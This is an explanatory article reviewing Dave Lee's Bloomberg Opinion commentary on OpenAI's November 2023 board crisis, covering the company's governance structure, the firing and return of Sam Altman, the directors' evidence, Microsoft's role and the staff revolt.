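# Dave Lee's Bloomberg Opinion commentary on OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis

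## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and what did Dave Lee publish about it?

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday and agreed to his return the following Tuesday night. Dave Lee wrote about the crisis that month as Bloomberg Opinion's US technology columnist. According to his website, he took up the post in early 2023, after four years as the BBC's Silicon Valley correspondent and a period at the Financial Times covering Amazon and other large companies. Lee's main conclusion was that OpenAI, despite its founding talk of serving humanity, had proved to be a tech company like any other.

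The idea that OpenAI might be a different sort of company rested largely on its unusual legal structure.

### The charity and its subsidiary

Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. This took more computing power than donations would pay for, so in 2019 the laboratory set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and offer its staff something like shares. The subsidiary later sold ChatGPT.

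OpenAI (2019) called the new company "capped-profit". Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they invested, and any return beyond that belonged to the charity. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $1 million could take out at most $100 million. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the subsidiary's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their stake. The subsidiary's operating agreement, excerpted in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, stated that the company "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to make one.

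The nonprofit's board of directors controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. The 2019 rules tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

The board of an ordinary Silicon Valley start-up usually consists of the founders, representatives of the largest investors and eventually one or two independents, as lawyers writing in LegalTech News (2024) pointed out. The largest investors therefore have a good deal of say over who runs the company. OpenAI's board had no investor representative. Microsoft, the largest backer, had committed $13 billion, but The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes that it got no seat on the nonprofit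 board in exchange. Investors also couldn't vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, which is the usual remedy. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, quoted Karen Brenner of New York University's business school as saying the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally".

How far the directors could legally go was not entirely certain. Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, holds nonprofit directors to largely the same duties as the directors of a business. They must inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care) and put the corporation's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). OpenAI's charter declared that its "primary fiduciary duty" (its chief legal obligation to act in another's interests) was to humanity. The lawyers in LegalTech News doubted that a board could serve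 only humanity, whose interests are hard to determine, and disregard the subsidiary's investors and staff. They accepted that this board had the legal power to remove Altman but questioned which reasons a board may act on.

OpenAI replaced the arrangement in October 2025, when the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This is a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors.

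### The six directors

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman; Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists the same six members and the same division between staff and independents.

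Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* describes the split as those four against Altman and Brockman. The full board does not seem to have debated and voted, since Brockman, the chairman, said afterwards that he had not known the meeting was taking place. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove a colleague by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

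The majority was narrow, since without Sutskever the independents would have had only three of the six votes. Before the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left earlier in 2023, the board had nine members, and four votes would not have been enough.

### From 17 to 22 November

The dismissal came when Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a tender offer, an organised purchase of existing shares. The offer would have let OpenAI employees sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

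- Friday 17 November. At about noon in California the board announced Altman's departure. In its statement, published by OpenAI (2023), the directors said that after a "deliberative review process" they had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to keep his job, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision about a minute before the public did, according to a report by Axios that Confino cites.

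- Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November. The directors negotiated over a possible return for Altman and Brockman, and Murati pressed to rehire both men. On Sunday the board replaced her instead with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates Murati's tenure from 17 to 19 November and Shear's from 19 to 21 November. During those two days Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

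- Monday 20 November. Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new AI research unit, as the Columbia Journalism Review recounted later that month. OpenAI's employees circulated a letter in which they threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. The letter gathered names quickly. Understanding AI, writing during the day, put the number at more than 500; Confino, late that evening, had it at more than 700 out of roughly 750 employees. Sutskever, who three days before had helped to remove Altman, was among those who signed.

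- Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 November. OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with an interim board of three: Bret Taylor, formerly joint chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman went back to their jobs without getting back their seats.

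Accounts differ on whether Altman returned on 21 or 22 November only because of time zones. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) is time-stamped 1:51 a.m. on Wednesday on the American east coast, which was 10:51 p.m. on Tuesday in California. That was just under 107 hours after noon on the Friday, California time. Lee gave the figure as "110 or so".

The announcement settled who would run OpenAI, but the formalities took another week. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 November that Altman was officially chief executive again and that Murati had returned to her old post. Microsoft was to get a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. In messages to staff that day (*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*), Altman and Taylor also promised an independent review of what had happened. Lee had finished his main column before any of this happened.

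### What Lee wrote, and when

That column is *The Winners and Losers in Sam Altman's OpenAI Kingdom*, which the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard republished in full from Bloomberg. Lee explained at the end that he was finishing it just as news of Altman's reinstatement came out. So he wrote it in a few hours, at the end of a week in which the facts had changed almost daily.

Lee arranged the column as a scorecard, with a short introduction and 13 brief entries under three headings. The winners were Nadella, Altman, "the simplicity of profit" and book publishers, who could look forward to another tale of a tech founder in trouble. The losers included rival AI companies, which had hoped to hire OpenAI's staff, along with the old board, Shear and the social network X. Lee also listed effective altruists, who try to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and some of whom are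 concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Directly below them he listed "the human race", with the explanation "See above". He placed Thrive Capital, Sutskever and the column itself under "Jury's out".

The ranking format limits how much weight Lee's judgements can bear. Each entry runs to a few sentences, and several are mostly jokes. Lee made his argument about OpenAI as an institution in three or four entries, chiefly those on profit, the old board and the effective altruists, and did not develop it. He wrote that his ranking was "subject to change" and that bigger conclusions about OpenAI's direction would have to wait until the company had named its permanent board, which he expected to have up to nine members.

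The column also shows small signs of haste. Lee wrote that Microsoft had escaped having to hire "around 700 OpenAI engineers". That number matches the signatures on the staff letter, but the signatories were nearly the whole workforce of 750 and included people who were not engineers. The error doesn't affect his point, and the column agrees with the other reports on the main events, including the make-up of the interim board and the departure of the three directors.

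Lee also mentioned in the column that he had written "earlier this week" about how the board's power had crumbled once those with money and data centres began to use their influence. Only his summary of that earlier column is available. He also wrote that "we" had explored the troubles of effective altruism earlier in the week, which could refer to the same piece or to a colleague's.

The other substantial source is *OpenAI vs. Sam Altman*, an episode of the podcast Crash Course released on 5 December 2023, two weeks after the column. The host, Tim O'Brien, who is Bloomberg Opinion's senior executive editor, questioned Lee and his fellow technology columnist Parmy Olson. Lee had more room here than in the column, and two weeks of hindsight. He could know by then that Microsoft was getting an observer's place, but not what the promised review would find, since Taylor didn't announce the law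 firm that would conduct it, WilmerHale, until 8 December.

The interview needs more careful handling than the column. Its transcript was generated by software and identifies Lee only as "Speaker 2". Such transcripts tend to get names wrong and omit small words, so Lee's exact wording is less certain there than in his column. Lee was also answering questions from O'Brien, who chose the topics and sometimes supplied the framing. Olson gave her own views in the same interview, and a careless reader could easily attribute them to Lee.

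Lee returned to Altman in *Altman Is His Own Risk Factor in OpenAI’s Mega-IPO*, a column that followed The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of him. In it, Lee discussed the complaint that Altman's competitive impulses had pushed safety aside. By then Lee had more than two years of further disclosures to draw on, so the column is poor evidence of what he thought in the week of the firing.

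## Why did Lee think the board failed?

Lee counted the old board among the losers, mainly because of how the directors removed Altman. He left open whether they were right to do it. In the version of his column republished by The Business Standard, he faulted them for communicating little and giving "no concrete examples" of the conduct that troubled them. Toner and McCauley obtained a promise of an independent investigation into Altman's leadership only as they were leaving, and Lee wrote that they "maybe should have done that first."

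In the Crash Course interview two weeks later, Lee said that the board's silence had led to speculation. His example was Q* (pronounced "Q star"), an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning. News reports on 22 November had suggested that the directors fired Altman over his handling of a breakthrough in the project, although the system could reportedly do only grade-school maths. OpenAI's later review found that neither product safety nor the pace of development had prompted the decision, so the rumour was probably wrong.

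Altman's side also filled the gap. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified in 2026 that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

Lee's entry on Emmett Shear describes how the same silence affected someone the board had hired. Shear, by Lee's account the board's third choice, took the job without a clear idea of why it was vacant, and many of his new employees reportedly greeted him with a middle-finger emoji. Lee treated this as an embarrassment for Shear, but it reflects at least as badly on the directors, who hadn't explained the dismissal to the person they were asking to run the company. Lee also wrote that Shear's future role was unclear. A week later, in the messages he and Taylor sent to staff, Altman thanked Shear for a "key and constructive role" in reaching the settlement, so Shear's two days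 in charge seem to have been more useful than they looked.

Lee offered two explanations for the board's defeat. The first was incompetence, in that the directors had moved against Altman without their "receipts", slang for documentary proof. The second was that commercial interests were so strong that the board perhaps "never stood a chance". The first is easier to check, because several of the people involved have since described under oath what evidence the directors had.

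### What the directors had in hand

Lee's complaint about the directors' silence was still accurate well after the crisis ended. On 7 December 2023, two days after the Crash Course episode came out, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI", but she declined to discuss specifics, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Toner gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had in some cases lied to it. The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI but hadn't told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

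Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey added detail to that last charge in March 2025. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of her account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

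These examples vary in strength. OpenAI considered ChatGPT a low-key research preview, and developers had had access to the underlying model since March 2022, so Altman may not have seen anything worth reporting. He said that he didn't benefit from the fund and that the arrangement was temporary. The safety approvals are harder to excuse, because Toner could compare what Altman had told the board with what the committee had done.

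The largest collection of evidence was a memo by Sutskever, which he described under oath in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records much of how he compiled it. The three independent directors had been discussing Altman with him, and one or all of them asked him for supporting screenshots. The 52-page memo opened with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that he wanted the directors to know about this conduct and that he thought dismissing Altman was appropriate. He sent them the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

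Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports from the trial that Sutskever spent about a year collecting this evidence. In the deposition, he described wanting Altman replaced for at least a year, rather than collecting evidence for that long. He said "planning" was the wrong word for it, because the idea wasn't feasible until several directors had left and a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman.

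So the board had examples but withheld them. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, reads Hagey's account as showing that the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied most or all of the screenshots. He points out that this doesn't explain why they also didn't tell Murati the reasons for the firing when they asked her to take over as chief executive.

The memo's serious weakness was that Sutskever had checked very little of it, as he conceded in his deposition. One passage said that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Another passage accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the company's lawyers thought the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review.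 Sutskever hadn't spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned, and didn't know whether the review had taken place. In Hagey's later account, the company's head lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to him, so the accusation may well have been right, but Sutskever couldn't have known that when he made it. He told the lawyers at his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

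The directors also had information that didn't come from Murati. They knew firsthand what Altman had told them about ChatGPT, and an employee had taken McCauley aside to ask whether she knew about the test in India.

Lee's phrase "without its receipts" meant that the directors had nothing ready to show to employees, investors or the press, and that criticism has held up well. He would have been wrong to claim that the board had no evidence, though he had no way of knowing that in December 2023.

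But giving examples might have helped less than Lee assumed. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes The New Yorker's 2026 investigation as finding no "smoking gun" in Sutskever's memo or in notes kept by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who later co-founded its rival Anthropic. Both collections record many small alleged deceptions, such as offering two people the same job, and a reader might dismiss any one of them. Toner similarly said that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for each of her own examples. The directors' case rested on the incidents taken together, which is hard to convey in a short public statement.

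Testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 supported the idea of a pattern. Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner attributed the firing to "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) recorded. The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May because he had brought them too late, so its verdict didn't settle whether Altman had been honest.

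### The investigation that came afterwards

The investigation that Toner and McCauley had secured ended in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which partly supported each side.

WilmerHale found that the public statement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman. Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the review had also concluded that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). But WilmerHale also found that the directors had hurried, given important stakeholders no notice, and acted "without a full inquiry" or a chance for Altman to respond. They hadn't foreseen that the firing would destabilise the company. These criticisms are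 close to what Lee had written in November, when he had almost none of this information.

The finding most helpful to Altman was that his conduct "did not mandate removal". But a board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to, and WilmerHale accepted that this board had the discretion to do so. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary also confirmed a "loss of trust" without explaining what had caused it. Readers therefore learned little about whether Altman had misled the directors.

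The summary's statement that concerns about product safety didn't lead to the decision is compatible with Toner's account, even though several of her examples involve safety. A director can believe that GPT-4 is reasonably safe and still object if the chief executive tells the board that a committee approved three features when it approved one. That objection is about his honesty, even though the inaccurate statement concerned safety review.

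People still dispute how independent the investigation was. Taylor and Summers, who got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, chose the law firm and oversaw its work. OpenAI never released a full report. The New Yorker's reporters, whom Zvi quotes at length, found that many current and former employees were shocked at how little the company disclosed. Altman told the reporters he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Sutskever, who had no obvious reason to praise the process, said he knew of nothing to make him doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

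Investigating first, as Lee suggested, would have carried a risk he didn't mention. Interviews with a dozen executives would probably have alerted Altman, and the majority against him was a single vote. But Sutskever had suggested in his memo people the board might want to talk to, and he recalled no discussion among the directors of doing so. He blamed the "rushed" process on the directors' inexperience in board matters. Even a few discreet conversations would have left them better prepared for the questions that followed.

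### Toner's paper

Lee's column also mentions a research paper by Toner that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and reportedly contributed to the breakdown of goodwill. "Her warnings may one day prove prophetic," he wrote. In the Crash Course interview, he suggested that oversight had been working until the firing, because a sitting director had been able to publish criticism of the company.

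The prediction has some support. In 2023, OpenAI announced that a new team working on controlling very advanced AI would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%, and OpenAI dissolved it in 2024. This fits a general worry that products would take priority over safety, but it doesn't test the specific criticisms in Toner's paper.

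Lee's second point has held up less well. Toner said that after the paper came out in October 2023, Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. In Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to go because of the paper, but McCauley had said no such thing. If that is accurate, the paper led Altman to try to remove one of the people responsible for supervising him, which is poor evidence of healthy oversight. Toner could publish freely, but she and her colleagues also needed accurate information from Altman, and by their account they weren't getting it.

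There was also a real case against Toner publishing the paper. Sutskever, who later voted with her to dismiss Altman, remembered it as praising Anthropic and called its publication "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Toner thinks the press has overstated the paper's importance. She said the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman when the dispute over it began.

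### A defence and a harsher attack

Lee took a moderate position, criticising the directors' methods without judging their decision. Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defended the decision. Zvi has also defended it, with the benefit of later disclosures. He argues that a director who lies to one colleague about what another has said, in order to get a third removed, has given the board sufficient reason to fire him. He agrees with Lee that the directors botched the execution, but thinks this has distracted people from Altman's conduct. His argument is strong if Hagey's account of the McCauley incident is right, but much weaker otherwise.

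Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, was far harsher than Lee. In an opinion article during the crisis, he blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism and argued that their misuse of it could have delayed the benefits of AI for everyone. His explanation of why they fired Altman doesn't fit what has come out since. WilmerHale traced the decision to a loss of trust, and the examples from Toner and Sutskever mostly concern honesty and management.

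Khosla's charge is stronger when applied to the days after the firing. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, Toner answered that this would be consistent with its mission. That weekend the remaining directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and Sutskever remembered Toner as the most supportive of it. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. An investor could reasonably find Toner's answer and the merger talks alarming, whatever he thought of Altman.

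### Could better preparation have saved the decision?

Lee's two explanations are compatible, since a board can mishandle a fight it would have lost anyway. Telling them apart would require knowing how employees and executives would have reacted if the directors had shown them good evidence on the first day.

Some later evidence suggests that better communication would have mattered. Murati had complained to the directors about Altman, and they were counting on her support. In Zvi's reading of Hagey's account, she turned against them largely because they communicated so badly. OpenAI's executives gave the board a 30-minute ultimatum while the directors were still reluctant to explain themselves. Sutskever said that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, so the board had no plan for persuading them.

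But Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and within three days both supported Altman's return. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but "definitely" not in November 2023. More documents wouldn't have removed the threat to the company, although an early explanation might have kept it from growing so large.

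Altman has since described the outcome in terms close to Lee's second explanation. In a podcast remark that came up at the trial, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own, according to California Insider. His description is accurate, but it doesn't show that the result was inevitable, so Lee was right to say "perhaps". The evidence that the board was incompetent is now very good. Whether any board could have won depends on how much of the revolt came from money and how much from three days without an explanation.

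## How did Lee explain the power of Microsoft, the staff and Altman himself?

Lee thought the board lost because other people controlled the money and data centres that OpenAI needed. In the column republished by The Business Standard, he called them "the real heavies", by which he mainly meant Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and, in 2023, its only supplier of computing power. Lee accepted that OpenAI could have existed without billions of dollars in backing, but thought it would have been much less successful.

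### Why Lee put Nadella first among the winners

Lee called Altman's return "a huge win" for Microsoft and Nadella. Microsoft had protected its investment (more than $10 billion, he said in the Crash Course interview) without having to take on about 700 OpenAI employees. Lee thought hiring them would have been slow and expensive, citing an estimate of $1 billion. He also expected other OpenAI investors to sue for whatever they could recover, and Microsoft's own employees, who had just been through layoffs, to resent the newcomers. He thought Microsoft had reason to fear competition regulators too.

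Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, had reached a different view at the start of that week, when Altman was still due to join Microsoft. He wrote that one could argue Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0" with no risk of an antitrust lawsuit. By his account, Microsoft already had a permanent licence to OpenAI's technology, short of artificial general intelligence. The licence covered the source code and the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Microsoft lacked only the people to develop the technology further, and they now seemed to be joining it. Microsoft would also no longer depend on a partner whose board had no obligation to make money.

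Thompson and Lee agreed about why the directors lost. Thompson wrote that the board had no leverage because OpenAI didn't have enough capital to be independent. But he saw Microsoft's hiring plan as a bargain, while Lee saw it as an expensive last resort that Microsoft was lucky to avoid.

A news agency article republished by TechCentral on 21 November supports Lee's view that moving OpenAI's staff to Microsoft would be difficult. Microsoft had frozen salaries for full-time staff that year, so a wave of very well-paid recruits would have been awkward. Some Microsoft employees were already unhappy that Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had outsourced so much AI work to OpenAI. The article also warned that people who left OpenAI couldn't rebuild its unreleased GPT-5 model at Microsoft without inviting claims of trade-secret theft. A licence as broad as the one Thompson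 described would have weakened such claims, but it wouldn't have stopped other investors from suing over their losses.

The best evidence of what absorbing OpenAI's team would have cost Microsoft comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which Microsoft was also a defendant. The technology news site GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft put the cost at roughly $25 billion, which would have matched the employees' pay and the equity they had not yet fully earned. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion from Nadella's trial testimony.

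Lee's figure of $1 billion was therefore far too low, at least for the whole package. $25 billion is about $36 million for each of 700 people, and nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. The higher figure strengthens Lee's argument, because it means Altman's return saved Microsoft much more than Lee supposed. It also makes Thompson's "$0" look wrong, although Thompson couldn't have known what Microsoft was prepared to pay.

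Nadella's own account is close to Lee's. He said in his deposition that hiring Altman's team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them all to competitors would have been worse. He told the jury in May 2026 that Microsoft had "wanted to hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He also said Microsoft would have kept its position in the technology if OpenAI had imploded. This fits Thompson's point about the licence and suggests Microsoft was less exposed than Lee implied when he wrote of its carelessness.

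### What Microsoft gained afterwards

During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft would never be surprised like this again. "I'll bet they won't," Lee commented. Microsoft had almost no warning. GeekWire reported that Murati phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, while Axios had reported at the time that Microsoft got one minute's notice.

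In the Crash Course interview, Lee counted the board observer among Microsoft's gains. The gain was modest because the observer had no vote, and Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, relayed reports that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or any other investor.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, telling OpenAI that it had seen "significant progress" over eight months and no longer needed the seat, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Redmond Channel Partner's *Antitrust Worries Pull Microsoft from OpenAI's Board* (2024) explained the move as a likely attempt to reassure competition regulators. This is plausible, because Apple abandoned a board role at OpenAI at the same time, as Fortune's *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI* (2024) reported.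 If so, Lee was correct to think that Microsoft had to worry about regulators, and even a seat without a vote was enough to cause trouble with them.

Microsoft's contracts gave it more influence than the observer did. Under the 2019 agreement, certain major decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block a merger, a dissolution or a change in OpenAI's structure. It later used this power in negotiating the 2025 restructuring, which needed its consent. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft also obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI.

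None of this gave Microsoft a vote on who should be chief executive, so in November 2023 it had to influence the outcome by other means, chiefly its offer of jobs.

Microsoft's financial gains from OpenAI have borne out Lee's choice of Nadella as the main winner. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, among court documents described by GeekWire, projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion investment. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and left it with 27% of the company. Later share issues may have reduced that percentage, but Nadella acknowledged in May 2026 that Microsoft still owned more of the company than the nonprofit did. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, which was about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than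 Xbox brought in.

OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft. It signed a $38 billion deal to use Amazon's data centres days after the restructuring closed, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. A future board that fell out with Microsoft could run OpenAI's models elsewhere, though it would still need a data-centre provider.

### Why did the staff revolt?

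Lee said little about the employees' motives. He mentioned their threatened exodus and the heart emojis they posted to show their allegiance to Altman, but the emojis appear in his entry on X, as evidence that the social network had briefly recovered its old importance.

Lee discussed the tender offer separately, when writing about Thrive Capital. He wrote that Thrive still intended to buy employees' shares, but that the timing and price were unclear. He didn't connect the planned sale to the revolt.

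If OpenAI had collapsed, employees' shares would have been worth little, so anyone hoping to sell had a strong reason to want the company intact. Bringing Altman back looked like the quickest way to achieve that. Many employees therefore had a financial motive, but that doesn't show how many acted on it.

Staff seem to have had other motives too. Scott wrote to colleagues during the weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Microsoft had not yet publicly offered anyone a job. The directors' failure to explain themselves had also given staff little reason to take their side. Nearly everyone signed the letter, so the signatures don't show who admired Altman, who was worried about their shares and who didn't want to be the last holdout.

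Few OpenAI employees seem to have wanted to work at Microsoft. TechCentral described engineers and scientists as wary of a corporation with some 200,000 employees because they thought about AI's effect on humanity rather than how it could improve Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They also had other choices. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that he had never received so many job offers so quickly.

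Microsoft's offer probably mattered anyway, because it made the threat to leave more believable. The letter said Microsoft had assured employees that its new subsidiary had jobs for all of them. Nadella testified that he hadn't wanted recruiters to pick the employees off, according to California Insider, but the offer also let 700 people threaten to resign together with much less risk of ending up without a salary than someone resigning alone in protest would face. Microsoft could therefore help defeat the board without hiring any of them.

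Lee mentioned both Microsoft's money and the exodus but didn't explain how each reinforced the other, which is the largest gap in his account of the board's defeat. The directors might have resisted either Microsoft or the employees alone. But Microsoft needed the employees because its licence was worth less without people to develop the technology, and they needed another employer to make their threat to leave effective.

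A smaller dispute in 2026 suggests that OpenAI's staff can also put pressure on its leaders. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter regulation of AI (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He then told employees he had no plans to give the second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026) drew on internal messages and credited the staff with changing his mind in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

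The comparison with 2023 is limited because Brockman was also facing a public backlash, and giving up a personal donation is much easier than giving up control of a company. But in 2023 the employees wanted the same result as OpenAI's biggest investor, which makes it hard to tell how much power they had on their own. In the later dispute, they opposed one of the two men they had fought to bring back.

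### Altman's reputation as protection

Lee argued in the Crash Course interview that Altman's reputation and network had protected him better than votes on the board would have. He connected this to Silicon Valley's habit of deferring to founders. Some founders turn that deference into legal control. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds special shares that let him outvote all of Meta's other shareholders. Altman, by contrast, owned no equity in OpenAI and had one of the six votes on its board.

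Altman did have an exceptional number of useful contacts. Thompson described him as one of Silicon Valley's best-connected executives and a prolific fund-raiser. Nadella texted him at 7:42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after the firing, to say he had an idea. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman.

Messages from the following Tuesday, which GeekWire published with the names restored, are even better evidence for Lee's argument. Altman no longer had a position at OpenAI, but he asked Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, what they thought of possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then helped choose the people who would judge his conduct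 by proposing the interim board that took over, with Taylor in charge of investigating his dismissal.

Altman didn't get everything he wanted. Smith thought Summers was too risky because he was "so mercurial" and would have a say over Altman's future, but Altman said he would accept him to save the company. Altman also had to go without a board seat until 2024, and D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, stayed on the board. The outgoing directors evidently still had some bargaining power, which Lee's nickname for Altman, "King Sam the Unsackable", rather obscures.

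The messages don't show that Microsoft controlled the choice of directors either. GeekWire compared its role to a "shadow veto", but Smith's objection to Summers failed. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft put forward 13 or 14 names and that OpenAI initially chose none of them. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024.

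Altman's personal standing is difficult to separate from the financial interests of the people who supported him. Nadella wanted to keep him partly because other valuable employees would follow him, perhaps to a new company or to Google. A less popular chief executive with the same investors might have been much easier to replace. Lee was probably right that Altman's reputation helped him more than another vote or two on the board could have, but it helped so much because Microsoft and the staff had so much to lose.

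Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the board candidates he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough "maturity" to make sure OpenAI didn't blow up.

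## What did Lee think the crisis showed about governing a safety-focused AI company?

Lee said in the Crash Course interview that OpenAI is a tech company. The industry's money ultimately determined who ran it, and he thought journalists should cover it accordingly.

During the crisis, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had argued nearly the opposite in The Atlantic, that OpenAI was not a technology company like the others. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Hao and Warzel's view helps explain how OpenAI's board could fire Sam Altman, when Meta's directors couldn't have fired Mark Zuckerberg. Lee's view helps explain how investors without a vote got the firing reversed.

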